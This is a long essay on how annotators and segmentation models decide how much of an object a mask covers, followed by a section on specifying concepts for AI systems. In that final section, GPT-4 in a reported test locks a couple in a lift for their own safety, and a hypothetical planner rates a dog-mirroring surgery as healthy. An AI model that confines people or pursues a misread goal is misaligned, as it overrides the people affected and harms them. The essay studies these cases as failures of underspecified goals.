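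If two annotators following a prescriptive guideline disagree about whether a mirror includes its frame, either one of them has misapplied the rule or the rule needs rewriting. In a descriptive project, meant to find out what people count as a mirror, the same disagreement is a result. Descriptive data is therefore harder to check, because an unusual answer may be either a careless mistake or a sincere opinion.

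Röttger and colleagues consider both approaches legitimate but think a dataset's creators should choose one and say which. The creators of many image datasets do neither. They give a short instruction that lets each annotator decide whether to include the frame, then publish one mask per object as if a rule had settled it. A user can't tell whether a missing frame reflects a policy or one annotator's habit.

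Annotation instructions are often unpublished. Rädsch and colleagues examined 76 medical imaging competition tasks for which labelling instructions could have been published, and found none published for 58 of them. They also surveyed 298 professional annotators, who named unclear instructions as the most common cause of problems in their work.

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) argues for preserving the variation in annotators' labels. People sometimes disagree because more than one answer is plausible, and a dataset with a single label per item hides this. A model trained on such labels cannot learn that annotators disagreed, and a test based on them penalises it for giving the other plausible answer. Plank therefore encourages researchers to publish every annotator's label instead of only the combined one, and to account for the variation in training and testing.

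Keeping labels separate takes little effort when they already exist, and it lets people combine them later, whereas the separate labels can't be recovered from a combined one. Separate labels are less useful to someone who has to act on them. The depth-camera method requires the boundary of this mirror's glass, and a record that half of the annotators included the frame doesn't establish which pixels to correct. One standard is also easier to test against and explain to users. Variation is only worth keeping if it reflects what people think, and in Rädsch and colleagues' later study, about a fifth of the images from Mechanical Turk had deliberately worthless annotations.

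When a project knows how people will use its labels, a rule for extent that fits that use is usually more helpful than a collection of annotators' opinions. The case for recording more than one extent is stronger if the labels are for general use.

### Combining several masks

A project that has several masks of an object but needs one usually takes a majority vote at each pixel, which Ye, Chen and Zhang (2023) call standard practice in *Confidence Contours*. Voting works well for drawing errors, because one person's slip outside the edge rarely coincides with another's. When people disagree about how far the object extends, voting can produce a mask that nobody drew.

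Suppose three people outline a teapot. One includes the body and handle, another the body and lid, and the third the body and spout. Each attached part gets one vote out of three, so the majority mask contains only the body. Suppose for a second teapot, one person includes everything and the other two include only the body.

| | First teapot | Second teapot |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | body, handle | body, handle, lid, spout |
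| Annotator B | body, lid | body |
| Annotator C | body, spout | body |
| Votes for each attached part | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Majority mask | body | body |

The two teapots get the same votes at every pixel, so they get the same majority mask, a pot without a handle, lid or spout. Two people drew that mask for the second teapot, but all three might consider it incomplete for the first. Publishing the share of votes at each pixel wouldn't distinguish the two cases either, because it doesn't show which parts each person included together.

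Comparing the majority mask with the original masks can make it look better than it is. If the first teapot's body covers 70 pixels and each attached part covers 10, any two annotators' masks have an IoU of 0.78. The majority mask has an IoU of 0.875 with each annotator's mask, so it scores best even though no annotator drew it.

Majority voting also gives everyone an equal say, however good their work is. Warfield, Zou and Wells (2004) propose a method that doesn't, in *Simultaneous Truth and Performance Level Estimation*, usually known as STAPLE. It assumes that there is one true mask and estimates that mask together with each annotator's reliability. An annotator's sensitivity p is the share of the true object that they include, and their specificity q is the share of everything else that they leave out. The probability W that a pixel belongs to the object is then:

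W = πA / (πA + (1 − π)B)

π is the probability before anyone has voted. A is the product of p for each annotator who included the pixel and 1 − p for each who left it out. B is the product of 1 − q for each who included it and q for each who left it out. The method starts by assuming that every annotator is almost perfect, calculates W for every pixel, uses the result to update each p and q, and repeats the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

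For both teapots, STAPLE started this way gives the same mask as the majority vote, the body alone. In an image of 1,000 pixels, all three annotators of the first teapot get a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.989. For the second, annotators B and C get a specificity of 1 and annotator A gets 0.968. A may have drawn as carefully as the others, but STAPLE cannot represent a different view of what a teapot includes, so it scores that view as poor performance. STAPLE makes more sense for a tumour whose edge is real but hard to see, because some experts may well be better than others at finding it.

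### Drawing two outlines

Ye and colleagues suggest having each annotator record a range. In their method, Confidence Contours, the annotator first outlines everything that definitely belongs to the object, then copies that outline and enlarges it to include everything that possibly belongs. If nothing is in doubt, the two outlines are identical. An annotator who was unsure whether the hallway mirror includes its frame could draw the smaller outline around the glass and the larger one around the frame.

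They tested this with 30 biology students, who outlined lung nodules (small spots that can be a sign of cancer) in the 400 scan images on which radiologists' outlines disagreed most. For each image, three students drew a single outline and three drew the two contours. Another 15 students worked on 200 artificial images of a blurry mass with faint branches, and had to decide which branches to include.

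Drawing both contours took 44 seconds per nodule on average, compared with 27 for a single outline. That is less time than two people would need to draw one outline each. The students found drawing both somewhat more demanding and frustrating.

Ye and colleagues measured disagreement by the distance between outlines relative to the object's size, rather than by IoU, which can stay high when the undisputed area is large.

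| Outline | Disagreement, lung nodules | Disagreement, artificial images |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Smallest | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Largest | 0.73 | 0.56 |

On the lung scans, students agreed better about what definitely belonged to a nodule than about where to draw a single boundary. They agreed no better about what possibly belonged than about the single boundary. "Possibly" seems to need its own guideline, since one person may include only likely parts while another includes anything conceivable.

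The two contours only partly captured other people's opinions. For the nodules, with a 5% tolerance, the smallest outline stayed inside the single outlines in 43% of cases, and the largest contained them in 40%. But the gap one student left between the two contours correlated at 0.59 with how much other students' single outlines varied, so people can to some extent anticipate where others will disagree with them.

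Models learned to predict the two contours about as well as a single mask. Ye and colleagues also showed the results to five medical experts, who found two clear outlines easier to use than a map with a different shade for each level of uncertainty. The experts thought the contours most useful when a distinct structure might or might not belong to the nodule, such as a hazy halo around a solid centre. One pointed out that doctors sometimes measure the halo and the centre separately in their reports. The experts found a single outline sufficient when no such structure was in doubt.

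A halo is close to the problem of the mirror's frame, but it records only one person's doubt. Two people who are equally certain of different extents will each draw their own outline twice. Telling annotators to include anything that other people might reasonably count would help, if they can think of what those people would say.

Two outlines also can't show which combinations of parts make sense. For the teapot, the smallest outline would contain the body, and the largest would add the handle, lid and spout. These outlines allow eight combinations of whole parts, but they don't show whether anyone would accept the body and spout without the handle. A separate mask for each part and a list of the combinations people accept would record this, but the masks would take longer to draw.

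## How do segmentation models choose between part and whole?

A segmentation model must return a mask even when the annotators who labeled its training data disagreed about whether a bottle includes its handle. Developers rarely specify which boundary the model should use. The mask therefore depends on how training combines the labels, and under ordinary training a narrow majority of annotators can determine whether the model includes the handle for every bottle.

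### What training does with split labels

For each pixel, a typical model predicts a probability p that the pixel belongs to the object. A loss function turns each prediction into a penalty, and training adjusts the model to minimize the average penalty. The usual loss function is cross-entropy, which gives a penalty of −ln p if the label includes the pixel and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, so a confident wrong prediction gets the largest penalty.

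Suppose a share q of annotators include the handle, and nothing in a photograph indicates who labelled it. The average loss on a handle pixel is then

L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

and its slope is

L′(p) = (p − q) / (p(1 − p))

The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the loss is lowest when p equals q. A well-trained model therefore predicts the share of annotators who include the handle. But most users need a mask, so the software keeps only the pixels whose probability is above a cut-off, normally 0.5.

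| Labels that include the handle | Best prediction for a handle pixel | Handle in the mask? | Labels that contradict the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | no | 10% |
| 45% | 0.45 | no | 45% |
| 55% | 0.55 | yes | 45% |
| 90% | 0.90 | yes | 10% |

If the share of annotators who include the handle rises from 45% to 55%, only one label in ten changes, but the model adds the handle to its mask of every bottle. It does this even though nearly half of the annotators left the handle out.

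A project can adopt a convention in this way without anyone choosing it. If the guideline doesn't mention handles, the model follows whichever choice is more common in the labels, and that can be a matter of luck. If 52% of annotators would include the handle, and each of the dataset's 100 bottles is labelled by a different person, there is about a 30% chance that most of the labels leave it out.

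The model can also learn several conventions at once. If one team included handles when labelling kitchen photographs and another left them out when labelling shop photographs, the model could learn to treat the same bottle differently in the two settings.

Other loss functions change the predicted probability but keep it on the majority's side of one half. Focal loss, a variant of cross-entropy that gives less weight to pixels the model already predicts well, moves the best prediction closer to one half. A loss based on the Dice score moves it further away. If the handle makes up a tenth of the bottle, the best prediction for the handle jumps from 0 to 1 as q passes one half.

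These models can also return a mask that no annotator drew, because they apply the cut-off to each pixel separately. If three people each labeled a teapot's body plus a different part, a model trained on their labels would return the body alone, as a majority vote does.

In *Segment Anything*, Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023) found signs that models learn a particular dataset's labeling conventions. They compared ViTDet, a detector trained on the COCO and LVIS labels, with their own model, SAM, which outlines whatever a user clicks on or draws a box around. They gave SAM ViTDet's boxes so that both models outlined the same objects. ViTDet's masks matched the labels better, scoring 51.0 to SAM's 46.5 on COCO and 46.6 to 44.7 on LVIS. But people who rated the quality of masks of LVIS objects preferred SAM's.

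Mintun and colleagues suspect that ViTDet had learned the quirks of the labels. LVIS masks, for instance, are simple polygons without holes. A model trained on them would learn to fill in the hole in a mug's handle, and would score higher for doing so. Their ratings measured the general quality of the masks, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference came from extent.

### Three masks for one click

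A click is even more ambiguous than a word. Someone who clicks on a shirt may want the shirt or the person wearing it. Mintun and colleagues say that a model with a single output will then average the valid masks. They gave SAM three outputs because nested masks are usually at most three deep: a whole, a part and a part of that part. Its successors, SAM 2 and SAM 3, also produce several masks for an ambiguous click.

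Three outputs aren't enough by themselves, because ordinary training would pull all of them towards the same average. SAM's training is winner-takes-all. If Lₖ is the loss of mask k on a given label, the loss for that label is

L = minₖ Lₖ

Training adjusts the model using only the mask with the lowest loss, so the model isn't penalized for the other two, however much they differ from the label.

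A simpler model with two outputs shows how this separates the readings. Suppose that early in training, the first output gives the handle a probability of 0.6 and the second gives it 0.4.

| Label | Loss of first output | Loss of second output | What training does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the handle | 0.51 | 0.92 | raises the first output's 0.6 |
| Leaves the handle out | 0.92 | 0.51 | lowers the second output's 0.4 |

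Over many labels, the first output's prediction for the handle moves towards 1 and the second's towards 0, so one learns the bottle with its handle and the other learns it without. The loss covers the whole mask, so each output can also learn which parts go together. Three outputs could learn the three different teapots, whereas a pixel-by-pixel average leaves only the bare body.

SAM then ranks its masks using an extra component that predicts each mask's IoU with the label. This component is trained to minimise squared error, so its best prediction is the average IoU across labels, and the ranking depends on how many labels match each mask. Suppose 55% of labels include a handle that makes up a tenth of the bottle, and the component is trained on every mask. The expected IoU is 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.9, or 0.955, for the mask with the handle, and 0.945 for the mask without it. If only 45% of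 labels included the handle, the order would reverse.

A program that takes only the top mask will therefore still follow the majority, but a person who wants the other mask can select it.

SAM offers a choice of three masks only after a single prompt. With two or more prompts, it returns one mask from a separate fourth output, because the three masks usually become similar when there is more information. In training, each additional click falls where the previous mask was wrong, so it gives information about the target's extent. A user who clicks twice on a mirror's glass also gets only one mask, even though neither click indicates whether to include the frame.

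Mintun and colleagues measured how well SAM picks among its three masks by testing it with single clicks on 23 datasets. SAM's top-ranked mask beat RITM, an earlier model for segmenting from clicks, on 16 of them. When the researchers instead scored whichever of the three masks best matched the label, SAM won on all 23. So on the other seven datasets, SAM produced masks good enough to beat RITM but ranked others above them.

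In a check for bias across groups of people, SAM did much better at outlining clothing than at outlining people when given one click at a random point.

| Target | Mean IoU, one click | Mean IoU, three clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 54–56% | 90% |
| Clothing | 76–81% | 91–92% |

The ranges cover people whom annotators perceived as feminine or masculine. Three clicks are enough for SAM to outline a person. With one click, it probably often returned a garment instead, though the extra clicks also corrected ordinary mistakes.

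SAM's training data contains many wholes and parts but doesn't connect them to words. Mintun and colleagues placed a grid of 32 by 32 points on each photograph, had SAM produce masks at every point, and kept the confident, stable ones. This produced nearly all of the dataset's 1.1 billion masks. The dataset can include one mask for the glass of a mirror and another for the framed mirror, but neither is named, so a model can't learn from them which one people call "the mirror".

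### Following one choice through a video

*SAM 2* (Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues, 2024) extended the model to video by adding a memory of earlier frames and of the user's prompts. A user clicks on an object in one frame and SAM 2 outlines it in the rest, so the first choice between part and whole affects the outlines in later frames.

SAM 2 predicts several masks on each frame when the click is ambiguous. If the user adds no further prompts, it carries forward only the mask with the highest predicted IoU for the current frame. Carion and colleagues give the example of a click on a bicycle's tyre when only the tyre is visible. Once the rest of the bicycle appears, the user could have meant either the tyre or the whole bicycle. The predicted IoU is a poor guide here because it estimates how well a mask fits a likely label, not which of the two the user had in mind.

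A user who is watching can correct the extent with another click in any frame, but an automatic system that counts bicycles or measures their speed would keep tracking the tyre. SAM 3 tracks objects in much the same way, predicting three masks per object in each frame and keeping the most confident. Meta has since released SAM 3.1, which processes all tracked objects together instead of one at a time. This makes tracking more efficient, and more accurate in crowded scenes, but it doesn't help the model determine whether the user meant the tyre.

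### Two readings of one phrase

SAM 3, released in November 2025, takes short noun phrases as prompts, so the hallway problem applies to it directly. For each phrase, it proposes up to 200 candidate objects and scores how likely each is to match. The glass and the framed mirror can therefore both be candidates for "mirror".

Carion and colleagues found that without special treatment, the model tended to return several valid but conflicting readings. Cross-entropy explains this, because when the labels for a phrase are split evenly between two readings, the loss is lowest if the model gives each a confidence of 0.5. Their evaluation keeps only candidates with a confidence above 0.5, so small fluctuations in confidence can determine whether a user gets the glass, the framed mirror, both or neither.

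Standard duplicate removal may not help. It typically deletes one of two masks if their IoU is above some limit, but the glass and the framed mirror have an IoU of only 0.69. Carion and colleagues detect such cases with intersection over minimum, which divides the shared area by the area of the smaller mask. For the mirror, this gives 2,400/2,400, or 1, because the glass lies entirely within the framed mirror.

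To choose between readings, they added an "ambiguity head" to the finished model. It contains two experts, which are small components that each give their own scores to the candidates. An ordinary mixture of experts would use a weighted average of their losses:

L = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂

Both experts would then learn from every label and end up near the same compromise. Carion and colleagues instead used the winner-takes-all loss so that each expert could specialise. One might learn to score the glass highly, and the other the framed mirror. Two experts worked best. With more than three, training became difficult because of mode collapse, in which some experts win too rarely to learn a distinct interpretation.

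A selector then decides which expert to use. It learns by predicting which expert had the lower loss on each training example. This arrangement reduced the number of overlapping objects in SAM 3's output by 15%. The head changes only the scores, so it can't redraw a mask or add an extent that SAM 3 didn't already propose.

The 15% figure measures how often SAM 3's answers conflict, not how often they are right. Most of the overlaps remained, though some may have been legitimate, such as a small box inside a larger one. A system could remove every conflict over "mirror" by always returning the framed mirror, but still be wrong for everyone who wanted the glass.

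The selector also learns from labels, using cross-entropy loss. If 55% of comparable examples favour the expert that includes the frame, the selector's best prediction for that expert is 0.55, and SAM 3 will include the frame. The selector predicts which reading the annotators would have used, so two people who type "mirror" for the same photograph get the same mask, even if one wants to correct a depth camera's errors and the other wants to erase the mirror.

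SAM 3's training may have made a majority reading even more common, because Carion and colleagues retrained the model more than a dozen times on data that came partly from its own proposed masks. If most verifiers would accept either the glass or the framed mirror as "mirror", but the model usually proposed the framed mirror, the next version would learn from labels that nearly all included the frame. The preference would grow even though no verifier had objected to labeling the glass alone.

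### Clicks and examples

The simplest way for users to choose how much a mask covers is to click again. SAM 3 accepts positive clicks on what the mask should include and negative clicks on what it should leave out, so one click on the wooden frame is usually enough to include or exclude it. Carion and colleagues used simulated clicks to compare the three generations of the model on 37 image datasets.

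| Model | Mean IoU, 1 click | 3 clicks | 5 clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 58.5 | 77.0 | 82.1 |
| SAM 2.1 | 66.4 | 80.3 | 84.3 |
| SAM 3 | 66.1 | 81.3 | 85.1 |

SAM 3 is slightly better than SAM 2.1 after three or five clicks but no better after one. We would expect this if much of the error remaining after one click comes from not knowing what the user meant, which drawing more accurate outlines can't fix. The table doesn't establish this explanation, because second and third clicks also repair badly drawn edges.

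A click corrects only one object. In a photograph of a mirror shop, removing the frame from one mirror's mask leaves the frames in all the other masks. Carion and colleagues describe SAM 3 as making a hard "mode-switch" from finding everything that matches a phrase to adjusting a single object.

To give SAM 3 an exemplar, the user draws a box around one object and marks it as a positive or negative example. The exemplar is meant to apply to every match, so SAM 3 looks for similar objects. Adding one positive exemplar to the phrase raised its score on images that contain the object from 58.8 to 78.1 on COCO and from 54.7 to 78.4 on LVIS. On SAM 3's own benchmark, three exemplars raised the combined score by 21.6 points. The gains levelled off after four exemplars because exemplars can't repair a poor mask.

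We can learn little about extent from these gains. The simulated user drew boxes around objects that SAM 3 missed and marked those it found by mistake, so much of the improvement probably comes from finding the right objects. The boxes also came from the labels, so if a picture has one mirror, a tight box around the labelled mirror already shows whether the label includes the frame.

Exemplars also have to agree with the phrase. Carion and colleagues warn that a user who types "fish" can't narrow the request to tails by drawing boxes around them. The model's behaviour is undefined when the prompts describe different things, and the user should change the phrase instead. It isn't obvious whether a box around the mirror's glass agrees with the phrase "mirror". The glass could be the whole mirror under one reading and only a part under the other, so exemplars are least dependable when the phrase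 is ambiguous, which is when the user most needs them.

### A number for granularity

*UnSAMv2* (Yu, Darrell and Wang, 2025) replaces SAM's three masks with a continuous setting. The user clicks on a point and chooses a number g, from 0.1 for the finest part to 1 for the largest whole.

The training needs no human labels. Software first finds candidate objects in 6,000 photographs, then divides each into smaller regions by grouping areas that look alike to another model. This gives a hierarchy of masks for each object. If Aᵢ is the area of a mask, and Aₘᵢₙ and Aₘₐₓ are the smallest and largest areas in its hierarchy, then the mask's granularity is

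gᵢ = 0.9 · (√Aᵢ − √Aₘᵢₙ) / (√Aₘₐₓ − √Aₘᵢₙ) + 0.1

Yu and colleagues then trained SAM 2's mask-drawing component to produce the right mask from a click and a value of g. Because g is relative to the hierarchy, it stays the same when the camera moves further away but changes when the same object belongs to something larger. Suppose the hallway mirror's frame has an ornament with an area of 100 square centimetres, and the same mirror also comes attached to a dressing table.

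| Region | Area (cm²) | g, mirror on its own | g, mirror on a dressing table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ornament | 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Glass | 2,400 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Glass and frame | 3,500 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Whole dressing table | 14,000 | not present | 1.00 |

Someone moving a slider can watch the mask and stop at the right place. But setting g to 0.81 won't select the glass of every mirror in a thousand photographs, because that value selects something else whenever the mirror is part of a piece of furniture.

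UnSAMv2 raised the mean IoU after one click from SAM 2's 58.0 to 73.1, and reduced the number of clicks needed to reach an IoU of 0.9 from 5.69 to 4.75. Presumably some of the gain comes from the number that UnSAMv2 receives along with the click, which would support the idea that one click often fails because it provides too little information.

Yu and colleagues also used a vision-language model, which processes both pictures and text, to predict g from the user's words. This version reached an IoU of 47.3, compared with 40.4 for the strongest earlier system. The user doesn't have to choose a number, but the result again depends on the model's guess about what the words include.

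### Naming the parts

A single number can't specify which parts to combine. If the teapot's body and handle together have almost the same area as its body and spout, the two combinations have almost the same granularity. *FlexPart* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes scales, thresholds and target numbers of parts as "semantically blind" because they don't specify which boundaries matter. *PartLLM* (2026) describes a model for 3D shapes that offers such settings. Users can ask for a coarse or fine division or for "about" a certain number of parts, but they can also name the parts they want or click on one.

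FlexPart, from October 2026, divides a 3D model of an object according to a written list of parts. Each entry has a name, a location and a shape, such as "right arm: upper right side of the torso, a tapering cylindrical limb". A user who lists "mirror" gets one region, and a user who lists "glass" and "frame" gets two. FlexPart labels anything not on the list as background.

Zhao and colleagues trained it on 57,000 3D objects that artists had built from separate components. They used Google's Gemini to group the components at up to three levels of detail and write the descriptions. During training, they randomly removed entries from the lists and relabelled those parts as background. The same object therefore appeared with different correct answers, and the model had to use the text to tell which one applied. A model can't learn this from a bottle dataset with one mask per bottle, because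 the correct answer never changes with the request.

FlexPart's overlap scores were 15% higher than the strongest competing system's on an established test set, and 22% higher on Zhao and colleagues' own test set. The most relevant test here has 190 requests for selected parts of 28 objects. When users gave only part names, FlexPart scored 35% higher than the best system controlled by clicks. That figure may not hold for other kinds of objects because the test included so few.

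Most people won't write a location and a shape for every part, so FlexPart includes a planner, a vision-language model that completes the list using pictures of the object. If the user writes only "mirror", the planner has to decide whether that includes the frame. SAM 3's selector makes the same guess, but the planner puts its guess in words, so the user can read which extent it assumed and change it before segmentation starts.

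### Finding a part that someone has named

Naming the part helps only if the model can find it. Mehrab, Alomari and colleagues (2026) report in *Reasoning-Guided Part-Level Visual Grounding via Reinforcement Learning* that multimodal language models, which take both text and images, locate whole objects well from free-form descriptions but struggle when the description names a part. The researchers attribute this to the lack of any hierarchy of objects and parts, since the models look for a part in a single step, as they do for an object.

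Their own system first finds the object, then looks for the part inside it, and then checks the result, zooming in if necessary. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way did better than 7-billion-parameter language models and SAM 3 on three datasets of labelled parts, so size alone doesn't explain the difficulty.

*PAR3D* (2026) reports a similar problem in 3D scenes. When a model uses one kind of internal query for both objects and parts, the two levels conflict and the model gets worse at locating parts. To address this, the paper gives objects and parts separate markers. If the request is for the arm of a chair, for example, the model learns to produce a marker and a mask for the chair as well as the arm.

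These failures differ from choosing the wrong reading of "mirror". Someone who asks for "the handle of the bottle" has made the extent fairly clear, so a model that returns the whole bottle is wrong. But the two problems make each other worse, because a user who gets the wrong extent will naturally try a more specific phrase, and current models are weaker at phrases that name parts.

### One reference mask for an open request

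Some systems combine a language model with a segmentation model to handle requests that don't name the object, a task called reasoning segmentation. *Revisit to Segment* (Yan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, SWiM. Its language model reasons about the request and produces boxes and points, which SAM 2 turns into masks. The language model largely decides how much the mask covers, because a box around the whole railing of a staircase leads to a different mask from a box around the handrail.

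Yan and colleagues examined cases in which SWiM's masks overlapped little with the reference masks. In one, the request could refer to either a handrail or the whole railing it belongs to. In another, it could refer to a fan's control unit or just the knob on it. In both cases, SWiM masked one and the annotator masked the other. The researchers conclude that scoring against a single reference mask may penalise a reasonable answer.

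Yan and colleagues contrast these with two cases in which the language model located the right things, a barbell and some glass windows, but SAM 2 drew incomplete masks, with IoUs of 0.40 and 0.19. The system can get a low score either by misdrawing the object or by choosing a different extent, and only someone who looks at the picture and the request can tell which happened. The researchers selected all of these cases as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common either problem is.

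An example that Yan and colleagues present as a success may have the same problem. SWiM was asked which part of a person indicates their role in a festival. Most of its first eight answers included a large headdress, but the reference mask covers the face. A majority vote over the eight masks had an IoU of 0.12 with the reference. When the model answered again with access to its earlier answers, it chose the face and scored 0.93. But a headdress seems at least as good an answer as a face, so the second attempt may only have come closer to one annotator's reading.

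SWiM's training also rewards agreement with a single mask. The model answers each training question 16 times, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. The largest part of the score measures how well the mask matches the reference. If eight answers outlined the handrail and eight the railing, and the reference covered the railing, training would make the model less likely to choose the handrail again. Cross-entropy produces the majority's convention by averaging labels, while this method directly rewards the reference's reading, but neither method accounts for whether the other reading was reasonable.

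In *Conversational Image Segmentation*, Sahoo and Gkioxari (2026) introduce a benchmark with even more open-ended requests, such as "comfortable seating areas" and "surfaces suitable for hot cookware". They acknowledge that what such phrases refer to depends on context, but each of the benchmark's 1,687 examples has only one accepted mask. A person checked that each mask was acceptable, but this doesn't show whether a larger or smaller one would have been acceptable too.

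SAM 2 originally produced about 70% of those masks. The benchmark may therefore favour models that segment objects the way SAM 2 does, including Sahoo and Gkioxari's own model, which uses SAM 2's components to draw its masks. If SAM 2 tends to include a sofa's legs and reviewers accept that, a model that outlines only the cushions will lose points on "comfortable seating areas".

Yan and colleagues suggest that models should produce several candidate masks for ambiguous requests, and that benchmarks should compare them with several masks that people have approved. SAM 3's main test set already scores a model's mask against the closest of three annotations, which avoids penalising a model for choosing the glass when only one of three annotators did. But it also gives full marks for the glass when the person asking needed the frame, because the test includes a phrase and a photograph but doesn't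 specify what the mask is for.

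## What does this teach about specifying concepts for AI systems?

Thirty people who knew the word "bottle" and could see the bottle still split about evenly on whether its handle was part of it. Developers and users give AI systems instructions containing words such as "harm", "the user's data" and "the task", which don't refer to anything with a visible outline, so we might expect their boundaries to be even less clear. "Delete the user's data" could cover only the files the user uploaded, or also the logs of what the user did, the backups, and the messages that other people still have in their inboxes.

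This inference contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that words like "harm" have unsettled boundaries. The second is that their boundaries are less settled than those of "bottle", which doesn't follow from the first. Courts, doctors and insurers have long argued about what counts as harm, while few people have had a reason to settle where a bottle ends.

### Knowing the word but not the reading

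*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 was asked to act as a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. A passenger had said that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus. A couple who seemed not to know this then got in and insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety. After being told that some time had passed, it eventually let them out, on the grounds that keeping them there risked doing more harm than good.

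GPT-4 evidently identified harms correctly, since infection and confinement are both harms. But the law doesn't specify whether a robot must prevent harm that people risk by their own choice, or how to weigh one harm against another.

A system that lacks a concept makes mistakes that people who have it don't make. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests written for people are valid for a language model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the ways people do. Otherwise a good score may show only "potemkin understanding", an illusion that arises when a model's answers don't fit any human understanding of the concept. By this standard, leaving the handle out of a bottle's mask differs from including a patch of the table, because about half the novices would accept the first mask and nobody would accept the second.

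More examples of bottles should help the model that included the table. They won't help the model that left out the handle much, because it could identify every part of a bottle and still lack information about which parts this user wants included. A single mask may not show which problem a model has, since a model may also leave out the handle because it failed to recognise it. Asking the model to outline the handle separately would help distinguish the two problems.

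### Boundaries that nobody drew

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, met a similar problem in thought experiments. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asks how to specify an agent that makes as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. Diamond seems a good choice because its definition looks exact. A companion article, *Ontology identification*, measures the amount of diamond by counting the carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. Even this definition leaves out the atoms at a diamond's surface, which have fewer carbon neighbours.

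Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. The agent's model of the world treats carbon atoms as basic, and its goal is to increase the number of suitably bonded carbon atoms. It then gets evidence that atoms have parts, so its best description of the world no longer contains any basic carbon. A person would redefine carbon as any atom with six protons. According to the article, no known formula would make the agent do the same. The agent might instead keep its old definition and act only on the tiny chance that it lives in a universe where carbon is basic. The ontology identification problem is how to find the things a goal refers to in a model that describes the world differently.

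Redefining carbon in terms of protons and neutrons also raises the new question of whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Most carbon atoms have six neutrons, but carbon-14 has eight. It is slightly heavier but forms the same bonds. Any such definition either includes it or excludes it, even if the programmers never considered the matter. *Ontology identification* compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person once we describe people by their brain regions and mental abilities, since a chimpanzee has some of these but not all. Annotators who label a mirror's glass and frame separately face the same kind of question when they join the parts into a whole. So a boundary that seemed settled can become uncertain again whenever a system describes the world in finer detail.

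John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* finds a difficulty in the person as well. It imagines someone who chooses actions to maximise

E[u(X)]

where E is the expected value, u measures how much the person values an outcome, and X stands for things in the person's own picture of the world, such as trees or other people's happiness. These things are latent variables, which means that the person infers them instead of observing them directly. An AI system's model has different variables, so to help, the system must work out which of them correspond to X. Sometimes none do. A person may care about the happiness of ghosts, for example.

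Suppose the owner of the hallway mirror tells a household robot to protect "the mirror". The owner may think of it as one thing, while the robot's model represents the glass and the frame separately. If the owner has always moved and cleaned them together, the robot can't tell from past behaviour which one matters. Wentworth makes the more general point that people's behaviour can't show how they value things their choices never affect. On this account, studying the owner more closely may not uncover a boundary, because the owner's picture of the world may not contain one.

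Wentworth is more hopeful in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). The hypothesis has three parts. First, most physical systems can each be described by a short summary that contains all the information relevant far away from the system. For example, to predict what a gearbox will do, we need each gear's angle but not the positions of its atoms. Second, people's everyday concepts are such summaries. Third, many kinds of mind, including AI systems, will learn roughly the same summaries. If all three parts are true, developers could specify human concepts precisely.

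In the comments on the post, Wentworth adds that natural concepts are approximately discrete. One person may have a finer notion of snow than another, but two people won't have notions that differ by an arbitrarily small amount. Similarly, different methods for grouping points on a chart might find six clusters, three or two, but not a continuous range in between. This fits the mirror, which has two obvious edges and few plausible boundaries between them. The hypothesis therefore predicts a short list of candidates for an unspecified boundary, but not which one a speaker means.

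A commenter on the same post gives a legal example. American law traditionally held that landowners controlled everything above their land without limit. After the aeroplane was invented, the law changed so that they couldn't forbid flights. The commenter thinks people redefined ownership to allow fast travel without giving up much of what they valued about owning land. Wentworth replies that the concept stayed the same and the written definition had been a poor proxy for it. But it is hard to see what in the older concept could have set the height at which ownership stops. On either view, the definition failed in a case its writers hadn't imagined.

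The hypothesis has had little testing on concepts like this. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticizes work on natural abstractions for repeatedly using gases, dogs, teacups and trees as examples, and very rarely discussing friendship or goodness. Its test cases include monogamy and consciousness, but don't yet cover parts and how they combine. One reader doubts that even "chair" is a natural concept, because the main thing chairs have in common is that a person can sit on them.

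Stuart Armstrong's work on concept extrapolation assumes that, for every concept, a case will eventually arise that the training examples don't settle. If a system has seen only bottles without handles, for instance, its examples don't show whether a handle is part of the bottle, so it needs other information to decide. *Concept extrapolation key posts* defines concept extrapolation as the skill of taking a concept defined in a narrow training situation and extending it safely to a more general one, and calls training data "always insufficient". Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, present the skill as a remedy for model splintering, in which concepts shift as the world changes.

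### Why optimisation leads to unclear cases

A segmentation model labels whatever photographs it receives. If few of the bottles in them have handles, few of its masks depend on whether a handle counts as part of the bottle. An agent that plans its own actions partly determines which cases arise, so unclear cases may be much more common in its plans than in its training data.

*Implications of automated ontology identification* (2022) describes a hypothetical system that plans robotic surgery on a pet dog. One possible plan would turn the dog's body into its mirror image. Every organ would be in perfect condition, so a scoring system trained on ordinary dogs might well rate the result as healthy. But the dog's molecules would have the wrong handedness for any food on Earth, and it would starve. No training example could have shown whether a mirrored dog counts as healthy, because no such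 dog has ever existed.

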